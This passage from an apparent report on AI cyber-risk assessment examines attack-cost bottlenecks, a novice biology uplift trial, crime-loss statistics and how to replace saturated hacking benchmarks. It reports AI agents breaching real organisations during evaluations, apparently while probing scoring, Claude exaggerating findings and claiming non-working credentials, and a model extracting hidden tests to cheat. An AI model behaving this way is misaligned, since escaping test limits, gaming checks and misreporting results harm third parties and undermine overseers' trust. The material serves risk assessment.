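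The data are still good evidence of adoption, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda had said most evaluations lacked. But the data cover only what Google could see, so they would miss a group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

To find the expensive stages, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 famous attacks since 2010, such as WannaCry, SolarWinds and the Equifax breach. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security specialist would need to repeat each stage without AI. The team valued a year of work at $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

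| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks where it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing malware and other tools) | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control (directing the malware remotely) | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

These shares limit how much AI can save an attacker at any one stage. If AI halved the cost of preparing tools, the whole attack would become 18% cheaper. If it made that stage free, 64% of the original cost would remain. An assessor could use this to decide which skills to benchmark, although the stages don't match benchmark categories exactly. For example, writing the code that exploits a flaw may count as preparing tools.

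The 13 attacks are also far from typical, because the team chose them for their exceptional impact. Including just one of them, SolarWinds, raised the experts' average cost for actions on objectives from $16,500 to $525,000. A gang that rents ransomware and attacks small firms has a very different budget.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking tasks chosen to match the bottlenecks. The model solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 40% on tasks about avoiding detection, 30% on malware development, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting flaws. The researchers conclude that most evaluations focus too much on exploiting flaws and too little on avoiding detection, where the model did best.

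That advice seems sensible, though the 6% is probably one success in 16, so the percentages are very rough. The results are also solve rates, from which Rodriguez and colleagues infer where costs might fall. They didn't time attackers working with and without Gemini, and they haven't compared the inferred savings with later changes in the number of attacks. The second comparison would show whether cheaper attacks lead to more harm.

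### Hacking ability outside the test

There is good evidence that hacking skill can carry over to real systems. Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention that Google's Big Sleep project used an AI agent in 2024 to find a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software. The security company XBOW reported similar discoveries. These projects were defensive, but an attacker needs to find the same flaws.

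Attackers have used AI for whole operations too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, so in a real operation someone has to check every claim. A benchmark score can miss this extra work, because a wrong answer in a CTF competition just scores zero.

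Some developers' models have reached real systems by accident. In August 2026, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

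These incidents show that AI systems can hack outside artificial puzzles, but we can't tell from them how often a system with a given score would succeed, because failed attempts are much less likely to become public. To estimate that, an assessor would need records of both successful and failed attempts by many models with different scores.

The evaluation incidents also don't fit SaferAI's risk scenarios, which all start with a person or group deciding to attack someone. In the Hugging Face case, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. A more accurate count of criminal gangs wouldn't improve an estimate of the risk from such incidents.

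### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

The best controlled evidence of a gap between scores and practical help comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

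Participants worked alone on tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team chose the AI models partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks. The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance.

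Other results were more favourable to AI. In growing cells, one of the three core tasks, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

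The AI models' benchmark scores didn't capture several of the participants' problems. Beginners often couldn't tell when an answer was wrong or think of a good follow-up question. The models frequently made mistakes with DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Participants who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells.

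#### What the trial says about expert forecasts

The trial also offers a rare check on expert forecasts, which SaferAI's whole method depends on. In a companion study, specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of people without AI and 27% of those with it would complete the core sequence, a gain of 15 percentage points. Both forecasts were much too high. A rough 95% range for the true difference runs from 9 points worse with AI to 6 points better, so a gain of 15 is very unlikely.

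The forecast looks less bad as a ratio, which is what SaferAI's equation uses. An increase from 12% to 27% is a ratio of 2.25, which is within Hong and colleagues' 95% range for the main outcome (0.24 to 2.62). The trial had too few successes, nine in total, to show whether AI made success less likely or twice as likely. A trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

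Other limits make the result hard to apply to current risks. The models date from mid-2025, with GPT-5 available only in the last weeks of the trial, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for advice. Someone with a newer system and more practice might gain more. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, simplified tasks and models with their safety filters switched off, so a novice outside the trial would have had a harder time. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case.

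The same gap may not exist in hacking, because a person in the laboratory had to carry out the AI's advice by hand, whereas an AI agent can run commands on a computer itself. The trial is better evidence about how to assess risk. High scores and a panel of experts both suggested a large effect, and only a test in which people attempted the work showed that the experts' numbers were wrong.

### Comparing predicted uplift with recorded losses

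Murray and colleagues propose testing their risk models directly against yearly damage figures. If a model predicts that damages will rise tenfold and the figures show no effect, that would be strong evidence against the model, and they should review their estimates.

Phishing is a natural place to try this check because it had the largest predicted uplift of SaferAI's nine scenarios. However, the figures Lukošiūtė and Swanda collected stop in 2024, and the prediction is for the AI of late 2025. SaferAI's baseline also assumes that AI as weak as GPT-4o gives attackers no significant help, so a flat phishing count up to 2024 is consistent with its numbers.

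The simulated experts explained their phishing estimate partly by AI's ability to write personalised emails. Models could already write decent emails in 2023, so if writing them had been an important obstacle for criminals, the 2023 and 2024 figures should have shown some increase. The flat trend is therefore modest evidence against the explanation, though it can't test the prediction itself.

Broader figures on losses show how hard it is to check whether scores track harm. The FBI's internet crime report for 2024 recorded losses of $16.6 billion, about a third more than in 2023. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware payments fell by about a third over the same period, from $1.25 billion to $814 million. The two figures moved in opposite directions even though criminals had much the same AI systems available for both kinds of crime.

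SaferAI's models would predict almost no uplift from that year's AI, so these changes give some idea of how much the totals move for other reasons. The 2025 pilot predicted that the AI models of early 2025 would increase expected harm by 20% to 40% in one scenario, if nothing else changed. An effect of that size would be undetectable when the totals rise or fall by a third from year to year. A tenfold increase would be obvious, but most of the estimates that matter are too small to check this way.

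#### Why a mismatch is hard to read

Suppose true losses from some kind of attack are $500 million a year and victims report 20% of them, so the official figure is $100 million. A new AI system then raises harm by 40%, but criminals have it only for the last three months of the year, so it adds 10% to the annual total. Better defences prevent a tenth of the losses, which brings the true total to $495 million. Victims also become slightly more reluctant to report losses, and the share reported falls to 18%. The official figure falls to $89 million, and a reader would probably conclude that AI had made no difference.

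Each of these assumptions is plausible. Companies often have reasons to keep a ransom payment quiet. Criminals need time to learn a new tool, and official statistics usually come out the following year. Defenders also use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, so better defence could keep losses flat even if the estimated uplift for attackers were accurate.

SaferAI's estimates also assume that safeguards don't work, so losses below the prediction could mean either that the experts overestimated how much AI can help criminals or that developers kept that help from them. The two explanations have opposite implications for whether to relax the safeguards. Safeguards probably weren't much of an obstacle to routine help in 2024, because Lukošiūtė and Swanda's neutral questions got through so easily. That result is little evidence about later systems or about requests for a complete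 attack.

An apparent match could be just as misleading. Recorded losses might rise by the predicted 40% because a new law required more companies to report attacks, or because one attack caused most of the year's damage. The FBI's total also covers many kinds of fraud, including investment scams that don't involve hacking. If losses from the modelled scenario made up 10% of a national total, doubling them would raise that total by only 10%.

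#### A fairer test

Comparing kinds of attack within one set of statistics would remove some of these problems. SaferAI's models predict a large increase in phishing by amateurs and, for late-2025 AI, a slight fall in ransomware attacks on large companies. If victims of each crime became 10% less likely to report it, the ratio of reported phishing to reported ransomware would stay the same. An assessor could check whether phishing losses grew faster than ransomware losses at large companies, rather than whether either matched an exact figure.

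This would still need care because the predicted fall in ransomware may come from how the simulated experts set their ranges, and an event like the closure of Freenom could affect only one kind of attack. Investigators could help by recording signs of AI use in each case, although an attacker who used AI to write an email or a script may leave no trace of it.

The prediction would also be more convincing if it were published in advance, along with the data series to be used and the result that would change the estimates. Murray and colleagues published their models in December 2025 and describe them as covering roughly the next 12 months. The first full-year figures suitable for this test will therefore be those for 2026, and most of them won't be available until 2027.

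## Replacing an indicator that has stopped informing

Cybench will have stopped being useful for comparing the strongest models about a year before the 2026 loss figures come out. Assessors therefore have to replace an indicator before anyone has confirmed that it worked. The new test must leave room for scores to rise and still help experts assess the same attack, but a harder test often resembles a different attack.

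### When to retire an indicator

The six-task rule for a 40-task benchmark is one case of a more general check. A benchmark no longer helps with leading systems if an assessor could not show that the next system was better than the current leader even if it got a perfect score. The right replacement depends on what has gone wrong.

| What has happened | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Leading systems solve nearly everything, but the tasks still resemble a step that attackers find hard | Harder tasks of the same kind |
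| Leading systems solve nearly everything, and a different step now holds attackers back | A different kind of test |
| Cheating or broken tasks change the score more than the choice of model does | Repair the test and rerun it before comparing systems |
| Weaker systems still get middling scores | Keep the old benchmark for them and add a new one for the leaders |

The last situation is common. *CyberGym*'s developers recommend a subset of ten tasks that mixes flaws that leading agents usually reproduce with ones they rarely reproduce. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) still uses it to test open-weight models.

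Waiting until a benchmark saturates leaves too little time to find a replacement, as the jump in Cybench scores in late 2025 showed. It would be safer to start looking once the leading system passes about half of the maximum attainable score.

### Harder settings of the same benchmark

The easiest way to replace the indicator is to switch to a setting of the same benchmark that gives the AI system less help. *CyberGym* has four settings, all of which give the system the source code of a vulnerable program.

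| Level | Extra information | Closest real situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Searching for an unknown flaw |
| 1 | A description of the flaw | Working from a brief public report |
| 2 | The description and a record of where the program crashed | Working from a detailed report |
| 3 | All of the above, plus the repair and the repaired code | Attacking machines that lack the latest patch |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws at Level 1 and 3.5% at Level 0, so withholding the description makes the test harder. But it also changes the kind of attack being tested. The gang in the small-firm ransomware scenario exploits known flaws that victims haven't patched, which is closest to Level 3. Moving to Level 0 would leave more room for scores to rise, but they would be less relevant to that scenario. Level 0 would suit a scenario in which a state looks for flaws that nobody else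 knows about.

Level 0 also has a scoring problem, because a system that finds a genuine flaw other than the repaired one will often crash the repaired program too and score zero. In the original tests, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed a repaired version, and 35 of those also crashed the latest release.

*CyberGym* also counts new flaws directly. Agents run on current versions of 431 open-source projects found 7 confirmed, previously unknown flaws with GPT-4.1 and 22 with GPT-5. This count is closer to what a defender or a spy agency would want to know, but it has no fixed scale as an indicator, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find and the software changes every month. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 on both the benchmark and this count. *CyberGym* concludes from this that the benchmark is a reliable proxy for real-world ability, but two models are very little evidence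 for that.

The same Berkeley group has since built *CyberGym-E2E*, which covers finding a flaw, proving it and repairing it. According to depthfirst, it has 920 tasks from 139 projects. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) contrasts its size with that of BountyBench, which has only 40 tasks because people prepared each one by hand. For estimating attack risk, finding and proving need to be scored separately from repair, since a system that writes good repairs mainly helps defenders. depthfirst also wants testers to count false alarms per confirmed flaw. That seems useful for attack models too, because a criminal must spend time checking each one.

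### Newer exploit benchmarks

A CyberGym task ends when the program crashes. An attacker who can only crash a server may interrupt a business but usually can't steal its data. To steal data, the attacker has to turn the flaw into an exploit, which makes the program run the attacker's own instructions.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests this step with 898 tasks: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The AI system gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to read a hidden flag, which requires gaining privileges it shouldn't have. An AI judge checks that the system used the intended flaw.

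The main tests had a two-hour limit and ran with standard defences, such as random memory addresses, switched off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes through the intended flaw | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
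| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

The official score, in the middle column, is the right one for judging how severe a particular flaw is, but a criminal can use any flaw that works. The flag count also avoids the AI judge, so it meets the static-scoring criterion. Its weakness is that a model may remember an easier, published flaw in an old version of the software. The last column is closest to a real attack, but it leaves out any task that a model could have solved only on a second attempt.

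The judge seems fairly accurate. On 58 exploits that people had labelled, GPT-5.5 agreed with all the labels and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 56. In the other two cases, Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted an unrelated flaw. Only Opus 4.6 judged the Mythos Preview runs, so the count of 157 may be slightly too high.

ExploitGym still had plenty of room for higher scores in May 2026. Epoch AI assumes that about 65% of its tasks can be solved, and Mythos Preview had solved only about a quarter of those. The benchmark can also distinguish between the leading models. Mythos Preview solved 66 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview failed. If the two models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times.

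Those 29 tasks also show why ExploitGym has no simple order of difficulty. Mythos Preview solved about 21% of both the V8 tasks and the tasks on ordinary programs, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better on V8, although Wang and colleagues describe V8 tasks as much harder. Kernel tasks were harder for both models, but GPT-5.5 solved 22 of them and Mythos Preview only 12.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) handles difficulty differently, by recording how far a system gets with each of only 41 flaws, all in V8. It groups 16 possible achievements into five stages. Nearly every model passes the first stage, reaching the faulty code, because it gets the patch and can see which lines changed. For five of the nine models, the table counts the flaws on which the model reached each later stage, in the best of three runs.

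| Model | Triggers the flaw | Controls some of the engine's memory | Gets past the engine's sandbox | Runs its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pass-or-fail score would have been zero for every model except Mythos Preview. Scoring by stage shows that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 fail at very different points. The stages also come closer to a true difficulty scale than any ranking of separate tasks, because each stage makes the next one possible. An assessor could ask experts what an attacker would gain from a system that gets past the sandbox for half of known browser flaws, which is a much clearer question than one about the 14th-ranked task.

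The scoring is fixed as well. For example, the grader tests whether an exploit can read memory by hiding a random number and checking whether the exploit returns it. Unlike ExploitGym's main test, ExploitBench leaves the browser engine's defences on.

The software around the model still affects the result. When Lee and Brumley added prompts during a run, GPT-5.5 reached the memory-control stage on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. Testing is also expensive, with Mythos Preview costing about $204 per run, or roughly $25,000 for three runs on each of the 41 flaws.

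The bigger drawback is that browser exploits aren't relevant to every attacker. A gang that breaks into internet-facing servers has little use for one, though a spy agency that sends its targets malicious links may need one. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) presents another staged test, KEX-bench, for the Linux and Windows kernels. It stops at five kinds of low-level control, so it measures part of the work of gaining administrator rights but not a complete attack.

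### Cyber ranges

Each of these benchmarks tests an attack on a single program. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the system has to carry out a multi-step attack, so a range can test whether the system keeps track of stolen passwords, chooses which machine to attack next and recovers from mistakes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called The Last Ones for this purpose. The AI system being tested starts with access to a simulated company network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones.

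Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

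Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement. If two versions were equally good, a gap as large as 3 completions against 6 would occur more than a third of the time. Even a successor that finished all ten attempts wouldn't be clearly better than one that finished six (p ≈ 0.09). The completion score on The Last Ones therefore has almost no headroom left unless AISI runs more attempts. The average number of steps completed is a better measure for weaker models, which may never reach the end.

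AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and thinks the newer models would perform better with more. Reports should therefore state the token budget alongside each score.

The Last Ones is a much better match than Cybench for Lateral Movement. It doesn't test how the gang gets in, because the system already has access. Its network also has no active defenders, so a noisy attack does as well as a quiet one. AISI plans to add defences, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) shows why they matter. Its attacking agent completed both military-style scenarios when nobody defended the network. One scenario had about 20 machines in seven network segments, so a larger network alone may not make a range hard.

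If a live defender is an AI system that improves every few months, the attacker's score may fall even though the attacker hasn't changed. An assessor would have to keep the same version of the defender, as with an AI judge, and replace it when real defences had clearly improved.

### Time horizons

A count of flags and a count of steps on a network have no common unit. A time horizon measures both by how long people take to do the same work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task it would complete with a chosen reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs. It isn't how long the system can work alone.

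Testers time people on a set of tasks, run the AI system on the same tasks, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In its usual form, the curve is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do a task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.69 has a 33% chance of completing a four-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute one, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

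*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. AISI applies the measure to its own collection of short, self-contained hacking tasks, at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

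The exact time horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are hard to know because AISI has too few tasks long enough to challenge them. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the trend measurable, but the capped results understate what a well-funded attacker could do. They are a poor input for SaferAI's risk models because SaferAI assumes that attackers make full use of a system.

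METR has the same difficulty with software tasks. It calls values above 16 hours unreliable, and The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long.

Cheating can matter even more than the lack of long tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes extracted hidden tests or source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways.

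| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An increase from 11.3 to 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings. AISI estimates that METR's 80% horizons have recently doubled about every 4.2 months, so the choice of rule makes a difference equal to roughly 19 months of progress. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a good reason to keep more than one indicator.

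Longer tasks would help, but someone has to time people on them. If three experts each tried 30 tasks that each took 40 hours, the timing alone would need 3,600 hours of skilled work. The human times are also noisy. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for this noise could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range from no change to a 60% reduction.

A long horizon in software doesn't imply a long horizon on every step of an attack either. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a system to read and operate a computer screen. AISI's cyber horizon is good evidence about the speed of progress, but a risk model for ransomware needs a measurement of the particular step being modeled.

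### Keeping the series comparable

A change of indicator can look like a change in risk. Suppose experts estimate that a gang using a model has a 15% chance of success based on the model's old benchmark score, but a 20% chance based on its score on a new benchmark. Estimated harm rises by a third although nobody has released a new model.

The assessor can detect this by running both benchmarks on the same models. METR did something similar when it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that took eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR (2026) attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small share to new testing software.

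Scores from the overlap can also put both benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fit this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

The method resembles the Rasch model, but with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks. $C_m$ is a model's capability, $D_b$ is a benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. Two models can be compared even if they were run on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks.

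For example, suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on it, so its capability is 0, and model B scores 73%, so its capability is 1. On a new benchmark, A scores 4.7% and B scores 11.9%. The equation then gives the new benchmark a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 3. A later model that scores 50% on the new benchmark has a capability of 3, so it would score about 95% on the old one.

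The link is fragile when the connecting models score close to zero. If the new benchmark has 40 tasks, a model that scores 5% has solved two. If the difficulty were estimated from that model alone, one lucky or unlucky task would move the estimate by roughly 0.4 to 0.7. Similarly, Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them. Two connecting models are also too few, because a line through two points always fits perfectly and can't reveal an error.

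An assessor can switch benchmarks too late, as Cybench and ExploitBench show. Mythos Preview is the only tested model that runs its own code in ExploitBench without its developer's special software, and it solved every Cybench task it attempted. No model has a middling score on both, so assessors can learn almost nothing from the overlap about how the two scales relate. ExploitBench's easier stages, or CyberGym, could connect them. ExploitGym takes many of its software vulnerabilities from CyberGym's collection, which makes those two easier to compare.

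#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general AI capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the uncertainty in any other model's score is uncertainty about its position relative to those two.

The index can continue after individual benchmarks saturate, as long as harder ones are added in time. But its scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale arbitrary and says the anchors may change. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, but no equivalent figure exists for ransomware losses.

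ECI also assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found exceptions, such as Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. This could be a serious problem in security, where a model might improve greatly at hacking and only slightly at everything else. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), ECI covers coding, mathematics, agent tasks, knowledge and writing, but has no separate group for cybersecurity. An assessor should apply ECI's method to cyber benchmarks rather than use ECI itself as the indicator.

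*Messier* (2026) uses the Rasch model to link individual tasks from different benchmarks, and reports that its ranking of AI models agrees with Epoch's. With task-level results, an assessor could drop the tasks that every model solves and keep the hard ones, instead of discarding the whole benchmark.

#### When to ask the experts again

Linked scales show which scores represent similar capability, but not what a system could help a criminal do. An assessor can reasonably reuse the experts' estimates from the old benchmark if the new one contains the same kind of task over a similar range of difficulty. The experts gave no estimates for systems above the old benchmark's ceiling, because nobody asked them about systems that strong.

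If the replacement is a different kind of test, experts need to make new estimates for every risk factor tied to the retired indicator, but not for the others. In the small-firm ransomware scenario, retiring Cybench would mean re-estimating five of the ten factors. Experts who used a cryptography puzzle to estimate a gang's chance of moving through a network would probably answer differently if they knew the AI system had completed 22 of 32 steps in a simulated network. They should judge at least one older model by both indicators, so that the assessor can measure how much the switch shifts the estimates. The published series should then show both values for that model and mark where the indicator changed.

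### The screen repeated

Applying SaferAI's five criteria to the scores available in 2026 gives a different result. The next table presents this report's own judgements for a scenario of ransomware attacks on small firms.

| Benchmark | Unsaturated | Community validation | Relevance and realism | Static scoring | Difficulty ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Fails: Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks it ran | Passes | Weak: isolated puzzles | Passes | Partly passes: human times give a broad order |
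| BountyBench, detect | Unknown: 12.5% in May 2025, with no later score | Weak | Partly passes: real software, but the gang uses known flaws | Passes | Fails: the ranking did little better than chance |
| CyberGym, Level 1 | Fails: 83.1%, with claims above 90% | Passes | Partly passes: real flaws, but only a crash | Passes | Partly passes: tasks with longer inputs tend to be harder |
| ExploitGym | Passes: 157 of 898 in May 2026 | Partly passes: new, but already in use | Partly passes: real flaws, but no web applications | Passes for flags, fails for the official score | Fails |
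| The Last Ones | Nearly fails: 6 of 10 attempts | Partly passes: a government institute runs it | Strong for Lateral Movement, but no defenders | Passes with a fixed token budget | Passes: the steps form a sequence |

None of the five benchmarks meets every criterion. The two best-validated ones have saturated, as expected if benchmarks take about as long to be adopted as to saturate. CyberGym is already accepted, as the developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM all report results on it. ExploitGym is at an earlier stage of adoption. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a developer's report on a set of cyber models, uses CyberGym and CTF tasks for numerical comparisons, and ExploitGym and ExploitBench to explore the limits of the models' abilities.

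ExploitGym's kernel tasks are a closer match for Privilege Escalation than ExploitBench's browser flaws, which have little relevance to this gang, although ExploitBench would do better on static scoring and difficulty. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the 193 kernel tasks, and only 8 of those with defences on. The tasks are not ordered by difficulty, but requiring that order is only a simplifying constraint. An assessor could instead show experts a sample of the flaws that a system exploited and ask about systems that solve 10%, 30% or 50% of the set.

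The Last Ones has a more serious problem because it lacks headroom, which is a main requirement. It is still the best available indicator of Lateral Movement for systems weaker than Mythos Preview. For stronger systems, the assessor needs a defended range or many more attempts. For Initial Access, BountyBench's exploit task is still a closer match than any of the newer tests, but someone would have to run it on current models. None of the candidates tests phishing or ransom negotiation.
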